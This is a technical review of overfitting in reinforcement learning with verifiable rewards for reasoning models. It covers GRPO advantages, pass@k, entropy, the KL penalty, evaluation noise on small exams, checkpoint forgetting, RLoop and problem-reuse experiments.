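# Overfitting in reasoning reinforcement learning: when training reward rises and held-out accuracy falls

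## Training a reasoning model on a fixed set of problems

Overfitting in reasoning reinforcement learning occurs when a language model keeps getting better at the problems it trains on while its accuracy on unseen problems stalls or falls. Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before answering, and many are trained through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model attempts a problem, an automatic check scores the final answer (usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong), and the training program adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, distinguishes RLVR, which scores answers with a program such as a unit test or an exact-match comparison, from the older practice of tuning a model to human preferences, which uses a learned model to score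 them.

Good problems with checkable answers are in limited supply, so developers train models repeatedly on the same fixed collection, called the prompt set. It is unclear how much harm this repetition does. Accuracy on unseen problems falls in some experiments, but in others it keeps rising long after the model has solved every training problem. Some apparent cases of overfitting have other causes, such as a flaw in the answer check or a numerical breakdown in training.

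### One training step

The common RLVR algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in DeepSeek's 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model that generates the responses.

At each training step, the training program draws a batch of problems from the prompt set, and the current model writes several independent responses, called rollouts, to each problem. The rollouts for one problem form a group. A checker extracts the final answer from each rollout and compares it with the stored answer. The program converts the resulting scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than its group. It then updates the model's weights, raising the probability of tokens (word fragments) in rollouts with positive advantages and lowering it for tokens in rollouts with negative ones. The next step draws other problems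 and samples from the updated model.

*DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. At each step, the system generates 16 responses to each of 512 problems and uses these 8,192 rollouts for 16 successive weight updates. The developers also rewrote their problems so that every answer is a whole number, because parsers can misread formulas and produce wrong rewards. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new version asks for a + b + c.

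The advantage formula is short:

advantage of a rollout = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose the model writes 8 rollouts for a problem and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, apart from rounding. *DAPO* scores wrong answers −1 where most others score them 0, but this doesn't change the advantages, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

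The same arithmetic for other groups of 8 gives:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

The update therefore strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard problem and strongly discourages a rare failure on an easy one. The reward depends only on the final answer, and every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a response reaches the right answer through a muddled paragraph, the update reinforces that paragraph along with the rest.

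GRPO also clips each update. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than a set fraction of its old value, typically 20%, the update stops pushing it further in that direction. This keeps a single batch from changing the model too much.

### When a whole group scores the same

In the first and last rows of the table, the 8 rollouts are either all correct or all wrong. Every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

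How often does this happen? Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the chance that a group of N rollouts contains both right and wrong answers, when the model solves the problem with probability p:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

With groups of 8, a problem that the model solves half the time gives a mix of correct and incorrect rollouts on 99% of visits. This falls to 57% at a 90% success rate and to about 8%, or one visit in 13, at 99%. The training signal from a problem therefore fades gradually as the model's success rate rises. When a nearly solved problem does produce a signal, it is mostly a heavy penalty on the one incorrect rollout.

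*DAPO* reports that the share of problems the model solved on every attempt rose throughout training. Fewer problems in each batch therefore contributed to the update, and the updates became noisier. *DAPO* addresses this with dynamic sampling, which draws extra problems and discards those whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, until the batch is full of problems with mixed results. The score on a competition exam rose from 42% to 50% when dynamic sampling was added, the last change in the paper's step-by-step comparison.

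Filtering matters for overfitting because the program still visits the solved problems but learns only from the rest. After many passes, the updates come from a shrinking and unrepresentative part of the prompt set, so a run with 17,000 problems can end up learning from far fewer.

Training is saturated once nearly every rollout on every training problem is correct. The reward then gives the model almost nothing to learn from. The model can still change somewhat, because an occasional wrong rollout produces a large advantage and any other terms in the objective continue to affect the updates.

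### Passes over the prompt set

One complete run through the prompt set is a pass, or epoch. Papers often report steps instead, and the conversion is:

passes = steps × problems per step / size of the prompt set

*DAPO* has 17,000 problems and uses 512 per step, so a pass takes about 33 steps, or fewer when the program discards groups and has to draw replacements. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RLoop*, trained on the same 17,000 problems and count 750 steps as roughly 45 passes, which is about 1,020 problems per step. That would fit either a batch of 1,024 or a batch of 512 for which the program discarded half the problems it drew. Step counts from two papers are hard to compare without converting them to passes, and even then the comparison is approximate.

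*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses a related number, the reuse factor, which is the total amount of training data divided by the number of unique problems. The paper holds the total fixed so that it can vary repetition without also varying the length of training, whereas adding passes over a fixed set of problems increases both.

In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate written solutions, a second pass shows it exactly the same text as the first, and it can learn that text by heart. In RLVR, a second pass repeats the problems and their stored answers, but the model has changed since the first pass and writes new responses. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the training distribution moving as the policy moves. With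 groups of 16, the model writes about 720 responses to each problem over 45 passes, and the only outside information it receives about each response is whether it was right or wrong.

Some evidence suggests that training on fresh responses helps. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of training a small model on its own correct solutions. One used solutions that the starting model wrote before training, and the other kept sampling new solutions from the model as it changed. The two performed about equally early on, but the second did clearly better later, when the model's current responses no longer resembled the old ones. The comparison doesn't show how many times a problem can be reused before it does harm.

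A second pass over the problems can also produce little that is new, because a model that has settled into one way of answering a problem will give nearly the same responses again. *DAPO* reports that in early runs, the responses within some groups were almost identical. The stored answer to each problem never changes, so the model may learn the answer rather than how to find it.

### Training reward and held-out accuracy

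Most of the evidence about overfitting comes from two curves, training reward and held-out accuracy. Training reward is the average score of the rollouts on the training problems, which the program already computes at every step. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on problems that never appear in training.

During the first pass through the problem set, training reward and held-out accuracy measure nearly the same thing, because the model has not trained on any of the problems before. It is only from the second pass on that training reward can rise for reasons that do not carry over to other problems.

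Held-out problems may come from the training distribution or from another source, and Tan and colleagues use both. They set aside 500 mathematics problems from the same pool as the training data and also test on separate mathematics benchmarks, programming tasks, logic puzzles and science questions. If accuracy falls on the 500 set-aside problems while training reward rises, the model has overfitted to the particular problems it trained on. If accuracy falls only on logic puzzles, the model may have learned mathematics well but lost some other ability. Papers call both outcomes a failure to generalize, which causes some confusion.

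Researchers had earlier studied the gap between the curves in game-playing agents, which for years were normally trained and tested on the same levels. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on between 10 and 10,000 mazes. Agents reached optimal training reward with every training set, but their results on unseen mazes varied drastically, and those trained on only 10 mazes did badly. A few agents with small training sets got worse on unseen mazes as training went on, though many others held steady. When the researchers randomly flipped the rewards of objects in the mazes, so that there was nothing general to learn, agents with small training sets still reached nearly full reward by memorizing the levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured the effect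 with a platform game called CoinRun. Every agent played for the same number of time steps, so agents with fewer levels repeated each one more often. With 100 levels, agents completed 99% of training levels and 67% of new ones. With 16,000 levels, the better of two network designs narrowed the gap to well under one percentage point.

These level counts probably do not transfer to language models, because the game agents learned everything from their training levels, while a reasoning model has been trained on a great deal of mathematics before RLVR starts. But the finding that perfect training reward can accompany very different results elsewhere long predates RLVR for reasoning models.

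### Pass@k, entropy and the KL penalty

Average accuracy doesn't show how successes are spread across questions. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses to a question is correct. If the model solves a question with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a question with a 5% success rate has a pass@32 of about 81%. High pass@k means the model can reach the answer to many questions, even if it rarely does so on the first try.

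Zeng and colleagues tested a model on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition with 30 questions, after ordinary RLVR. Its average accuracy over 32 attempts per question was 31%, and its pass@32 was 63%, or 19 questions. It failed all 32 attempts on each of the other 11. With the same 31% chance of solving every question, its pass@32 would have been nearly 100%.

The two measures can move in opposite directions during training. *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning made its model's most frequent answer correct more often but did not improve pass@k. Researchers still disagree about whether RLVR mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find or also expands the set of problems it can solve, as Plyusov and colleagues recount.

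Entropy measures how spread out the model's choices are at each next token. It is zero when one token is certain, 0.69 (in natural-log units) when two tokens are equally likely, and about 0.06 when they split 99 to 1. Entropy tends to fall quickly in plain GRPO runs, and *DAPO* attributes part of this to the clipping rule. With a 20% limit, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in a step, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1. Likely tokens can therefore become nearly certain while unlikely ones barely gain probability. Raising the upper limit to 28% kept entropy higher in the paper's runs.

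The KL penalty addresses a related problem, the loss of variety among correct responses. KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model, often the one that training started from. In the version that Wang and colleagues analyze, training maximizes expected reward minus a coefficient γ times the divergence. They show that under the best possible policy, each response's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward/γ), then rescaled so that the total is 1. Wrong responses therefore become less likely relative to correct ones, while correct responses keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model. Without the penalty, the objective doesn't preserve those odds, and a model that puts all its probability on one correct response per problem gets the same training reward as one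 that spreads it across several.

*DeepSeekMath* used the penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. *DAPO* dropped it, arguing that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to reason at length. Others have followed, including *AgentMath* (2025), which gives exploration as the reason, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). Two studies of repeated training may therefore disagree because only one of them kept the penalty.

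### How much a 30-question exam can show

Many claims about overfitting are based on AIME accuracy that rises and then falls by a few points. The exam is so short that its scores are noisy, and a drop of that size may be noise.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats exam questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. With one right-or-wrong answer per question, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. A score of 31% on 30 questions has a standard error of √(0.31 × 0.69/30) = 0.084, or about 8 percentage points, and a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 48%.

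To reduce the variance in measured accuracy, many reasoning papers ask each question many times, typically 32, and average the results. Part of the variance comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and averaging over 32 attempts divides that part by 32. The rest comes from the choice of questions, some of which happen to be easy for this model and some hard, and repeated sampling doesn't reduce it. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, even unlimited resampling removes only two thirds of the variance.

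The AIME figures above give a rough estimate of the standard error in a real case. With 11 questions at zero and an overall average of 31%, the spread between questions alone makes it at least 4 points, even if the other 19 questions were all equally hard. The upper end is still about 8 points. Treating the 30 × 32 = 960 answers as independent would give 1.5 points, a mistake that Miller warns against. Underestimates like this seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistics library, reports that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. The ranking in Verma's 36-question evaluation changed when the evaluation grew to 500 questions.

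To detect overfitting, the analyst usually needs to know whether a late checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) is worse than an earlier one. A paired comparison helps a lot. The analyst takes the difference between the two checkpoints' scores on each question and computes the standard error of those differences. Two checkpoints from one run tend to find the same questions hard, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) works this out for HumanEval, a programming exam with 164 questions, at 50% accuracy. When the analyst compares plain averages, two models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. If the same pattern held on a 30-question exam,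 the smallest difference detectable with both methods would be between 5 and 9 points. That is enough to confirm a collapse in accuracy, but marginal for the smaller declines that many papers show.

Wang also gives an example from real training curves, in which researchers tested two runs from the same checkpoint on 500 software tasks. With one answer per task, the paired difference between the runs was only weakly significant (1.7 standard errors). It became clear (3.5 standard errors) when they averaged the results over five consecutive checkpoints. This averaging requires no extra training because the checkpoints already exist, but it blurs the exact step at which a decline begins.

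A smooth accuracy curve can show a decline that another 30 questions of the same kind would not reproduce. Every point on the curve comes from the same questions, so its fluctuations reflect only the noise in the model's answers. The paired standard error across questions is worth reporting next to the curve because it accounts for the choice of questions, but it does not account for variation between training runs. A second run with a different random seed may peak at a different step or not decline at all, and retesting the first run's checkpoints cannot show whether it would.

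## A run of about 45 passes over 17,000 mathematics problems

Zeng and colleagues saw a decline in long training that they called "RL overfitting". They applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. They used the DAPO algorithm and its 17,000 problems, generated 16 rollouts per problem, and limited each response to 2,048 tokens. They validated on the AIME 2024 exam.

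Training reward rose for more than 700 steps, but AIME accuracy and pass@32 stalled or fell from about step 140 (roughly 8 passes). In another plot in the paper, accuracy peaks near step 300 (roughly 18 passes) and then declines steadily. Accuracy may have levelled off near step 140 and begun to fall near step 300, but a peak on a 30-question exam is hard to place, and the onset is uncertain by at least a factor of two. The run ended near step 750 when its gradients exploded, which is a separate kind of failure.

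### Forgetting between checkpoints

Zeng and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each validation problem at a series of checkpoints and compared the checkpoints in pairs to find out what had changed during training. For each pair, the learning rate (unrelated to the optimizer setting of the same name) is the share of problems that only the later checkpoint solves, and the forgetting rate is the share that only the earlier one solves. The learning matrix and the forgetting matrix contain these rates for every pair. Subtracting the forgetting matrix from the learning matrix gives the net change in the share of problems solved.

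Forgetting often exceeded 10% and reached about 35% between distant checkpoints. On a 30-question exam, that is 3 to about 10 questions. Throughout the run, the model also solved questions that earlier checkpoints had failed. So the set of solved questions changed a lot even while the curve was flat, and performance stalled because the model began to lose about as many questions as it gained.

Some of this forgetting must be chance. A problem seems to count as solved here when at least one of the 32 solutions is correct. Under that rule, a problem that the model solves in 3% of attempts has a 62% chance of counting as solved. If the same checkpoint were tested twice, there would be a 23% chance that the problem counted as solved the first time but not the second, and so looked "forgotten".

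Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give a test for this. If the success rate hasn't changed between two checkpoints, each correct answer is equally likely to turn up in either batch of samples. The probability that all c correct answers fall in the earlier batch of 32 is therefore

C(32, c) / C(64, c)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. This is 50% for one correct answer, 25% for two, 6% for four and 2.6% for five. An individual case of forgetting is convincing only if the earlier checkpoint solved the problem about five times in 32 and the later one never did. Zeng and colleagues don't report those counts. However, chance alone would produce roughly as much forgetting between neighbouring checkpoints as between distant ones, and their highest rates were between distant ones.

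They also measured how much the wording of the solutions changed. They defined the similarity of two solutions as the number of distinct pairs of adjacent words or tokens that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. They averaged this over all 32 × 32 combinations of solutions to each problem, and then over problems, to get one score for any two checkpoints. Solutions from the same checkpoint typically scored above 0.26, and solutions from different checkpoints scored below 0.2, with lower scores the further apart the checkpoints were. The formula as written compares each solution with itself when both sets come from one checkpoint, which would account for about 0.02 of that gap. This doesn't affect the decline between increasingly distant checkpoints, which shows that the model's wording kept changing, though new wording is not in itself a loss of ability.

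Other runs show the same turnover. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, trained the same base model with GRPO on 4,000 problems and saved eight checkpoints. The last checkpoint solved 79.8% of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the test half of the MATH collection, but 86.2% of the problems were solved by at least one of the eight. On the harder OlympiadBench, the figures were 41.0% and 57.3%. Fine-tuning the model on written solutions instead produced larger gaps, so this kind of forgetting also happens outside reinforcement learning.

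An any-of-eight score is generous because it gives each question eight chances. On a four-option multiple-choice exam, eight rounds of random guessing would answer 90% of the questions correctly at least once. *Agentic-OPD* (2026), which describes a smaller model trained to answer questions by searching, uses a stricter standard of at least three successes. The model's last checkpoint solved 2,808 tasks, while 4,553 tasks were each solved by at least three of its 100 checkpoints. But with 100 checkpoints, a model with a steady 5% chance of solving a task would meet that standard 88% of the time.

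Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues divided 64 attempts per question among eight checkpoints of a related model. This beat 64 attempts from the last checkpoint by more than 19 points on AIME 2024 and by more than 4 on AIME 2025. Dividing the attempts would gain nothing if every checkpoint had the same chance on each question, so the earlier checkpoints could do things that the last one could not.

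### Accuracy and pass@32 against the base model

Zeng and colleagues tested the trained model on three more sets of problems and compared it with the base model (the same model before RLVR). The last column under each measure gives the results for RLoop, their remedy.

| Test set | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: ordinary RL | Accuracy: RLoop | Pass@32: base | Pass@32: ordinary RL | Pass@32: RLoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
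| AIME 2024 | 6.0 | 31.0 | 37.6 | 46.7 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| MinervaMath | 8.5 | 18.4 | 19.9 | 31.6 | 29.6 | 32.6 |
| Omni-Math | 8.0 | 19.8 | 21.0 | 36.2 | 30.0 | 37.0 |
| MATH-500 | 24.7 | 56.8 | 58.9 | 76.0 | 70.2 | 80.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning at least doubled accuracy on every set. Pass@32 rose on AIME, from 14 questions to 19, but fell on the other three sets. It fell by 29 problems out of 500 on MATH-500, but by only about five problems on MinervaMath, which could easily be noise.

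The researchers took these figures from the checkpoint with the best AIME result, not from the end of the run, so the table describes the model near its peak. Pass@32 had already fallen at that checkpoint, before or separately from the later decline in accuracy.

A good part of the accuracy gain in the table may come from the model learning to finish in time and put its answer where the checker reads it. Chen and colleagues tested the same base model on MATH-500 and got 64.5%, against 24.7% here. Their score for the untrained model is higher than Zeng and colleagues' score for the trained one. They allowed 4,096 tokens and accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, a looser rule that helped the base model on every benchmark. Under this rule, pass@32 still fell after training, but by less, from 92.6% to 89.7% in their GRPO run.

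### Restarting from an earlier model

RLoop aims to keep solutions that a model finds and then loses during a long run. It begins with 200 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, or about 12 passes, and stores the rollouts. From these it keeps only correct solutions to hard problems, meaning those the model solved less than 10% of the time during this phase. It then discards the trained weights, returns to the model that started the phase, and fine-tunes it for one pass on these solutions. The fine-tuned model is the starting point for another 200 steps.

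The hard-problem filter is there because fine-tuning, unlike GRPO, weights every correct solution equally. Without the filter, fine-tuning would keep reinforcing solutions to problems the model always solves.

After three rounds, RLoop beat the ordinary run on all four sets. Both used 600 steps of reinforcement learning. The paper's headline gains of 9% in accuracy and 15% in pass@32 are relative, and the averages rose by 2.9 and 7.4 percentage points. The pass@32 gain is three questions on AIME and 49 on MATH-500, and the MATH-500 gain is much harder to attribute to the choice of questions.

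Within each 200-step phase, the model forgot roughly as much as in the ordinary run, but it forgot much less from one phase to the next. Token entropy generally rose in both runs and stayed similar between them, so a collapse in entropy doesn't explain why the ordinary run lost coverage.

The comparison doesn't show which part of the method produced the gain. It could be the restart, which removes whatever drift has built up in the weights; the stored rollouts, which come from many checkpoints; or the filter, which concentrates on rare successes.

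### Was repetition the cause?

Zeng and colleagues attribute the decline to the model specializing too closely in its training distribution and forgetting solutions it found earlier. They suggest over-optimization on a fixed set of problems as the likely cause of the exploding gradients, but not of the decline. Their experiment can't show whether repetition also caused the decline, because the number of passes and the length of training rose together. Separating the two would have required a second 750-step run at the same batch size on about 765,000 fresh problems. Without that run, the decline could equally have come from a long drift away from the base model that would have happened on any data.

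RLoop's three phases made about 36 passes over the same 17,000 problems, as many as the ordinary run made in 600 steps, and its accuracy kept improving. Repetition alone was therefore not enough to cause a decline. It might still be enough in an uninterrupted run, because restarting also discards anything the weights have memorized.

All four exams come from outside the DAPO collection, so the results can't show whether the model overfitted to its particular training problems or to their general type. The paper suggests that pass@32 rose on AIME alone because AIME resembles the training problems more than the other sets do. But AIME is also the exam that showed the decline. If the model were specializing in its training distribution, performance should fall least on the exam closest to that distribution.

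AIME was used both to select the checkpoints and to test them, which inflates the AIME scores of both methods. This affects the other three test sets less.

Chen and colleagues ran the missing test, using held-out problems from the same source as the training problems. They trained the same base model for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems from the training half of MATH, with 8 rollouts per problem, and validated on MATH-500. Training success and held-out accuracy rose together for five passes. After that, training success climbed from 68.7% to 77.1% while held-out accuracy stayed at around 72%. This is mild overfitting, since further improvement on the training problems neither raised nor lowered accuracy on unseen ones.

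The stall came after 5 passes in this run and about 8 in the other. The step counts were much further apart, at 35 and 140, although the batches were about the same size. This suggests that passes may matter more than steps, but the runs also differed in their problems and algorithm, and two runs are very little evidence.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a fall on held-out problems in a different field, formal verification. The run made about 13 passes over problems in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check that code meets its specification. At the final checkpoint, training reward had reached 0.752 and validation reward had dropped to 0.539. The reward gave partial credit for several things, including valid syntax, so the gap doesn't measure correctness alone.

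Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, trained a model on an arithmetic puzzle in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. Every 10 steps, they kept only the strongest direction, known as the rank-1 component, of the total change in each weight matrix since the start of training. The restricted model got much lower training rewards than one trained with ordinary GRPO, but its test accuracy was only marginally lower. Much of the extra reward in the ordinary run evidently came from changes that hardly helped on the test. But removing those changes hurt the model on a safety benchmark.

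### Does RLVR narrow what a model can solve?

The pass@32 results are part of a wider dispute. If accuracy on unseen problems rises while pass@k falls, the model has become more reliable on some problems but no longer solves others even in k attempts, which isn't overfitting in the usual sense.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The researchers also followed a run on 2,000 competition problems, in which accuracy on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256, the share of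 problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model more often find solutions it could already reach, and that it adds no fundamentally new ones.

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues took the opposite view. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had kept to a single field, such as mathematics, and stopped before real exploration could begin. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. Longer training alone doesn't seem to be enough. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that extending a run caused a sharp drop on a programming benchmark, and that resetting the reference model and the optimizer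 state restored progress. Unlike RLoop, this kind of reset keeps the trained weights.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, retested the ProRL models with thousands of attempts on most questions. Four of ProRL's authors took part. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of the model solved 48 that its base model never did, and failed 175 that the base model had solved. The gains were mostly outside mathematics, which fits part of the ProRL argument, and on a few puzzle types the first version stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts tested. But losses outnumbered gains outside mathematics too. In one counting task, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the base model 40%.

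Wen and colleagues object to the measure itself. With enough attempts, a base model can hit the right answer through faulty reasoning, and pass@k gives it full credit. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and counted a response only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also argue that GRPO should favour sound reasoning even though it rewards only answers. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with a lower probability β, then in large groups

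expected advantage of a sound response = (1 − s)(α − β) / σ

where s is the share of responses with sound reasoning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α exceeds β and some responses are unsound.

Lucky guesses probably inflate the base models' mathematics scores, but they don't seem to explain them fully. Yue and colleagues read the responses to 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them. They found the same for 5 of 6 hard AIME questions. The same reversal also appeared in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every unit test.

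Chen and colleagues tested their own run on three held-out sets from other sources. After 20 passes, the model solved 38 of the 265 problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, but failed 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved. Most of the 38 gains involved only one or two correct answers. Counting only problems with five or more correct answers leaves 3 gains and 32 losses. Chance would produce such a gain or loss only 3% of the time for a given problem. RLVR may well have taught this model to solve a few new problems, but the evidence for the losses is much stronger.

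Training on correct answers can make solvable problems unsolvable. Adding a small KL penalty did not prevent this for Yue and colleagues. Accuracy stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower, even though in theory the ideal policy under the penalty, discussed earlier, makes every correct response more likely. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the loss to small rollout groups. The problems at risk are those the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. At a 1% success rate, a group of 8 contains no correct rollout on 92% of visits, so the problem contributes no reward signal on those visits. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the same weights and make the model more certain in general, so the rare correct solution can become less likely before training samples it. Zhou tested this by holding the model close to its base distribution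 on the at-risk problems only. Across three random seeds, accuracy and coverage at many attempts were both better than with plain GRPO.

A similar loss can happen on problems the model often solves. Plyusov and colleagues calculate how often a group contains right and wrong answers but misses a particular rare type of correct solution:

chance of missing it = (1 − r)^N − (p − r)^N − (1 − p)^N

Here p is the overall success rate, r is the part of that rate due to the rare type, and N is the group size. With p = 50% and r = 5%, the chance of an update that reinforces only the familiar approach is 45% for groups of 2, 66% for groups of 8 and 19% for groups of 32. Very small groups often produce no update, and large ones usually include the rare solution. The common choice of 8 is the worst of the three because it usually produces an update but often misses the rare solution.

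Chen and colleagues restricted training to certain problems to find which updates do the harm. When they updated only on problems with no correct rollout among 8, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult test sets. Updates on problems the model already solved more often could lower pass@256. Standard GRPO gets no signal from an all-wrong group, but their version scored each wrong response −1 without subtracting the group's mean, so training pushed the model away from its failed attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also starts from the fact that standard RLVR has no successful attempts to reinforce on the problems most in need of new reasoning, but it proposes a staged curriculum.

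Researchers also disagree about when gains and losses occur. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows the range of problems a model can solve and later widens it, because prolonged training encourages exploration. Chen and colleagues saw the reverse over 20 passes, with newly solved problems peaking early and losses accumulating. Wu and colleagues likewise found models that gained coverage on AIME 2025 and Minerva partway through training but ended below where they had started. Longer runs with regular resets could still widen the range later, but ordinary training on a fixed set of problems has so far tended to narrow it.

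## Equal training budgets with fewer distinct problems

Repetition and the length of training increased together in the 45-pass run. Tan and colleagues separated them by varying the reuse factor while keeping the total number of training samples fixed. A run of 50,000 samples can use 50,000 problems once each or 2,000 problems 25 times each.

In the reuse runs, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 using GRPO, with batches of 512 problems and a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.001). They repeated each setting three times. The final error rate on 500 problems held out from the training collection hardly changed up to 25 uses per problem. It rose moderately beyond that, and at 100 uses the researchers saw clear signs of overfitting.

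### What else changes at 100 uses

Tan and colleagues don't state how many samples each of these runs used in total. Their collection has about 50,000 problems, so if one of the runs never repeated a problem, the total was at most about 50,000.

With 50,000 samples, a run lasts about 98 batches. If each problem is used 25 times, there are 2,000 distinct problems, enough for about four batches. If each is used 100 times, there are 500, which is less than one batch, so every batch contains nearly the whole prompt set.

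Repetition also changes the order of the problems. Tan and colleagues sorted each subset from easy to hard and kept that order on every pass. Without repetition, the model trains on the easiest problems in its first few batches and the hardest in its last few. With 2,000 problems it goes from easy to hard every four batches, and with 500 each batch mixes nearly all the difficulties. The run at 100 uses has effectively lost its curriculum, which could explain some of the extra error. In that run, each problem also comes back in the next batch, so the model has little time to change before training on it again.

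Equal numbers of samples also don't guarantee equal training signal. A small prompt set is easier to solve completely, and solved problems stop contributing to the GRPO update. In the 20-pass run on MATH described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that the share of problems with at least 7 correct rollouts out of 8 grew from 16% to 64%. A 500-problem run may therefore learn from far fewer than 50,000 samples.

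The choice of problems is a smaller concern. Each run drew its own random subset from the full collection. If the researchers had nested the small subsets inside the larger ones, one unrepresentative set of 500 problems could have affected several settings. A random set of 500 can still miss some kinds of problem, but with three repeats, a single unlucky draw is less likely to explain the result.

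A more basic limitation is that the reuse comparison reports only the final error. "Overfitting" at 100 uses means that the model ended up worse than models trained on more problems. Its held-out accuracy may have peaked and then fallen, as in the 45-pass run, or risen throughout but ended lower than theirs. Only scores from intermediate checkpoints could show which happened.

The reuse runs were also short, at 50,000 samples or fewer. Held-out accuracy stalled after 37,500 samples (five passes over 7,500 problems) in Chen and colleagues' run, and after roughly 140,000 in the 45-pass run. The reuse runs may have stopped before the problems of long training appeared, so they are better evidence about how much repetition hurts a short run than about what happens after hundreds of updates.

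Repetition alone may not explain the stall at five passes. In one experiment, using each problem 25 times barely hurt performance, so five uses are unlikely to be a general limit. Chen and colleagues' model may have learned most of what it could from the MATH problems, in which case new problems of the same kind would not have helped much either. This is only a plausible reading, because the two experiments used different problems and different versions of the model.

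All the training problems were mathematical. In Tan and colleagues' main runs, which did not vary how often problems were reused, training improved scores on other mathematics exams but barely changed them on programming and science questions. The 14-billion-parameter models got worse at a set of logic puzzles as training went on. Getting worse in another field is therefore weak evidence that a run repeated its problems too often.

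### Checkpoint scores over 15 and 20 passes

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 passes over 5,000 problems and tested it during training. One run used competition mathematics. Another used web questions, mostly from science and engineering, and a small language model compared each answer with the reference answer. The scores below are percentages. AIME combines the 2024 and 2025 exams, and GPQA has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

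| Training problems | Passes | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 75.6 | 11.7 | 40.4 | 7.3 |
| Mathematics | 5 | 78.4 | 11.9 | 47.5 | 81.1 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 80.8 | 13.1 | 45.0 | 80.5 |
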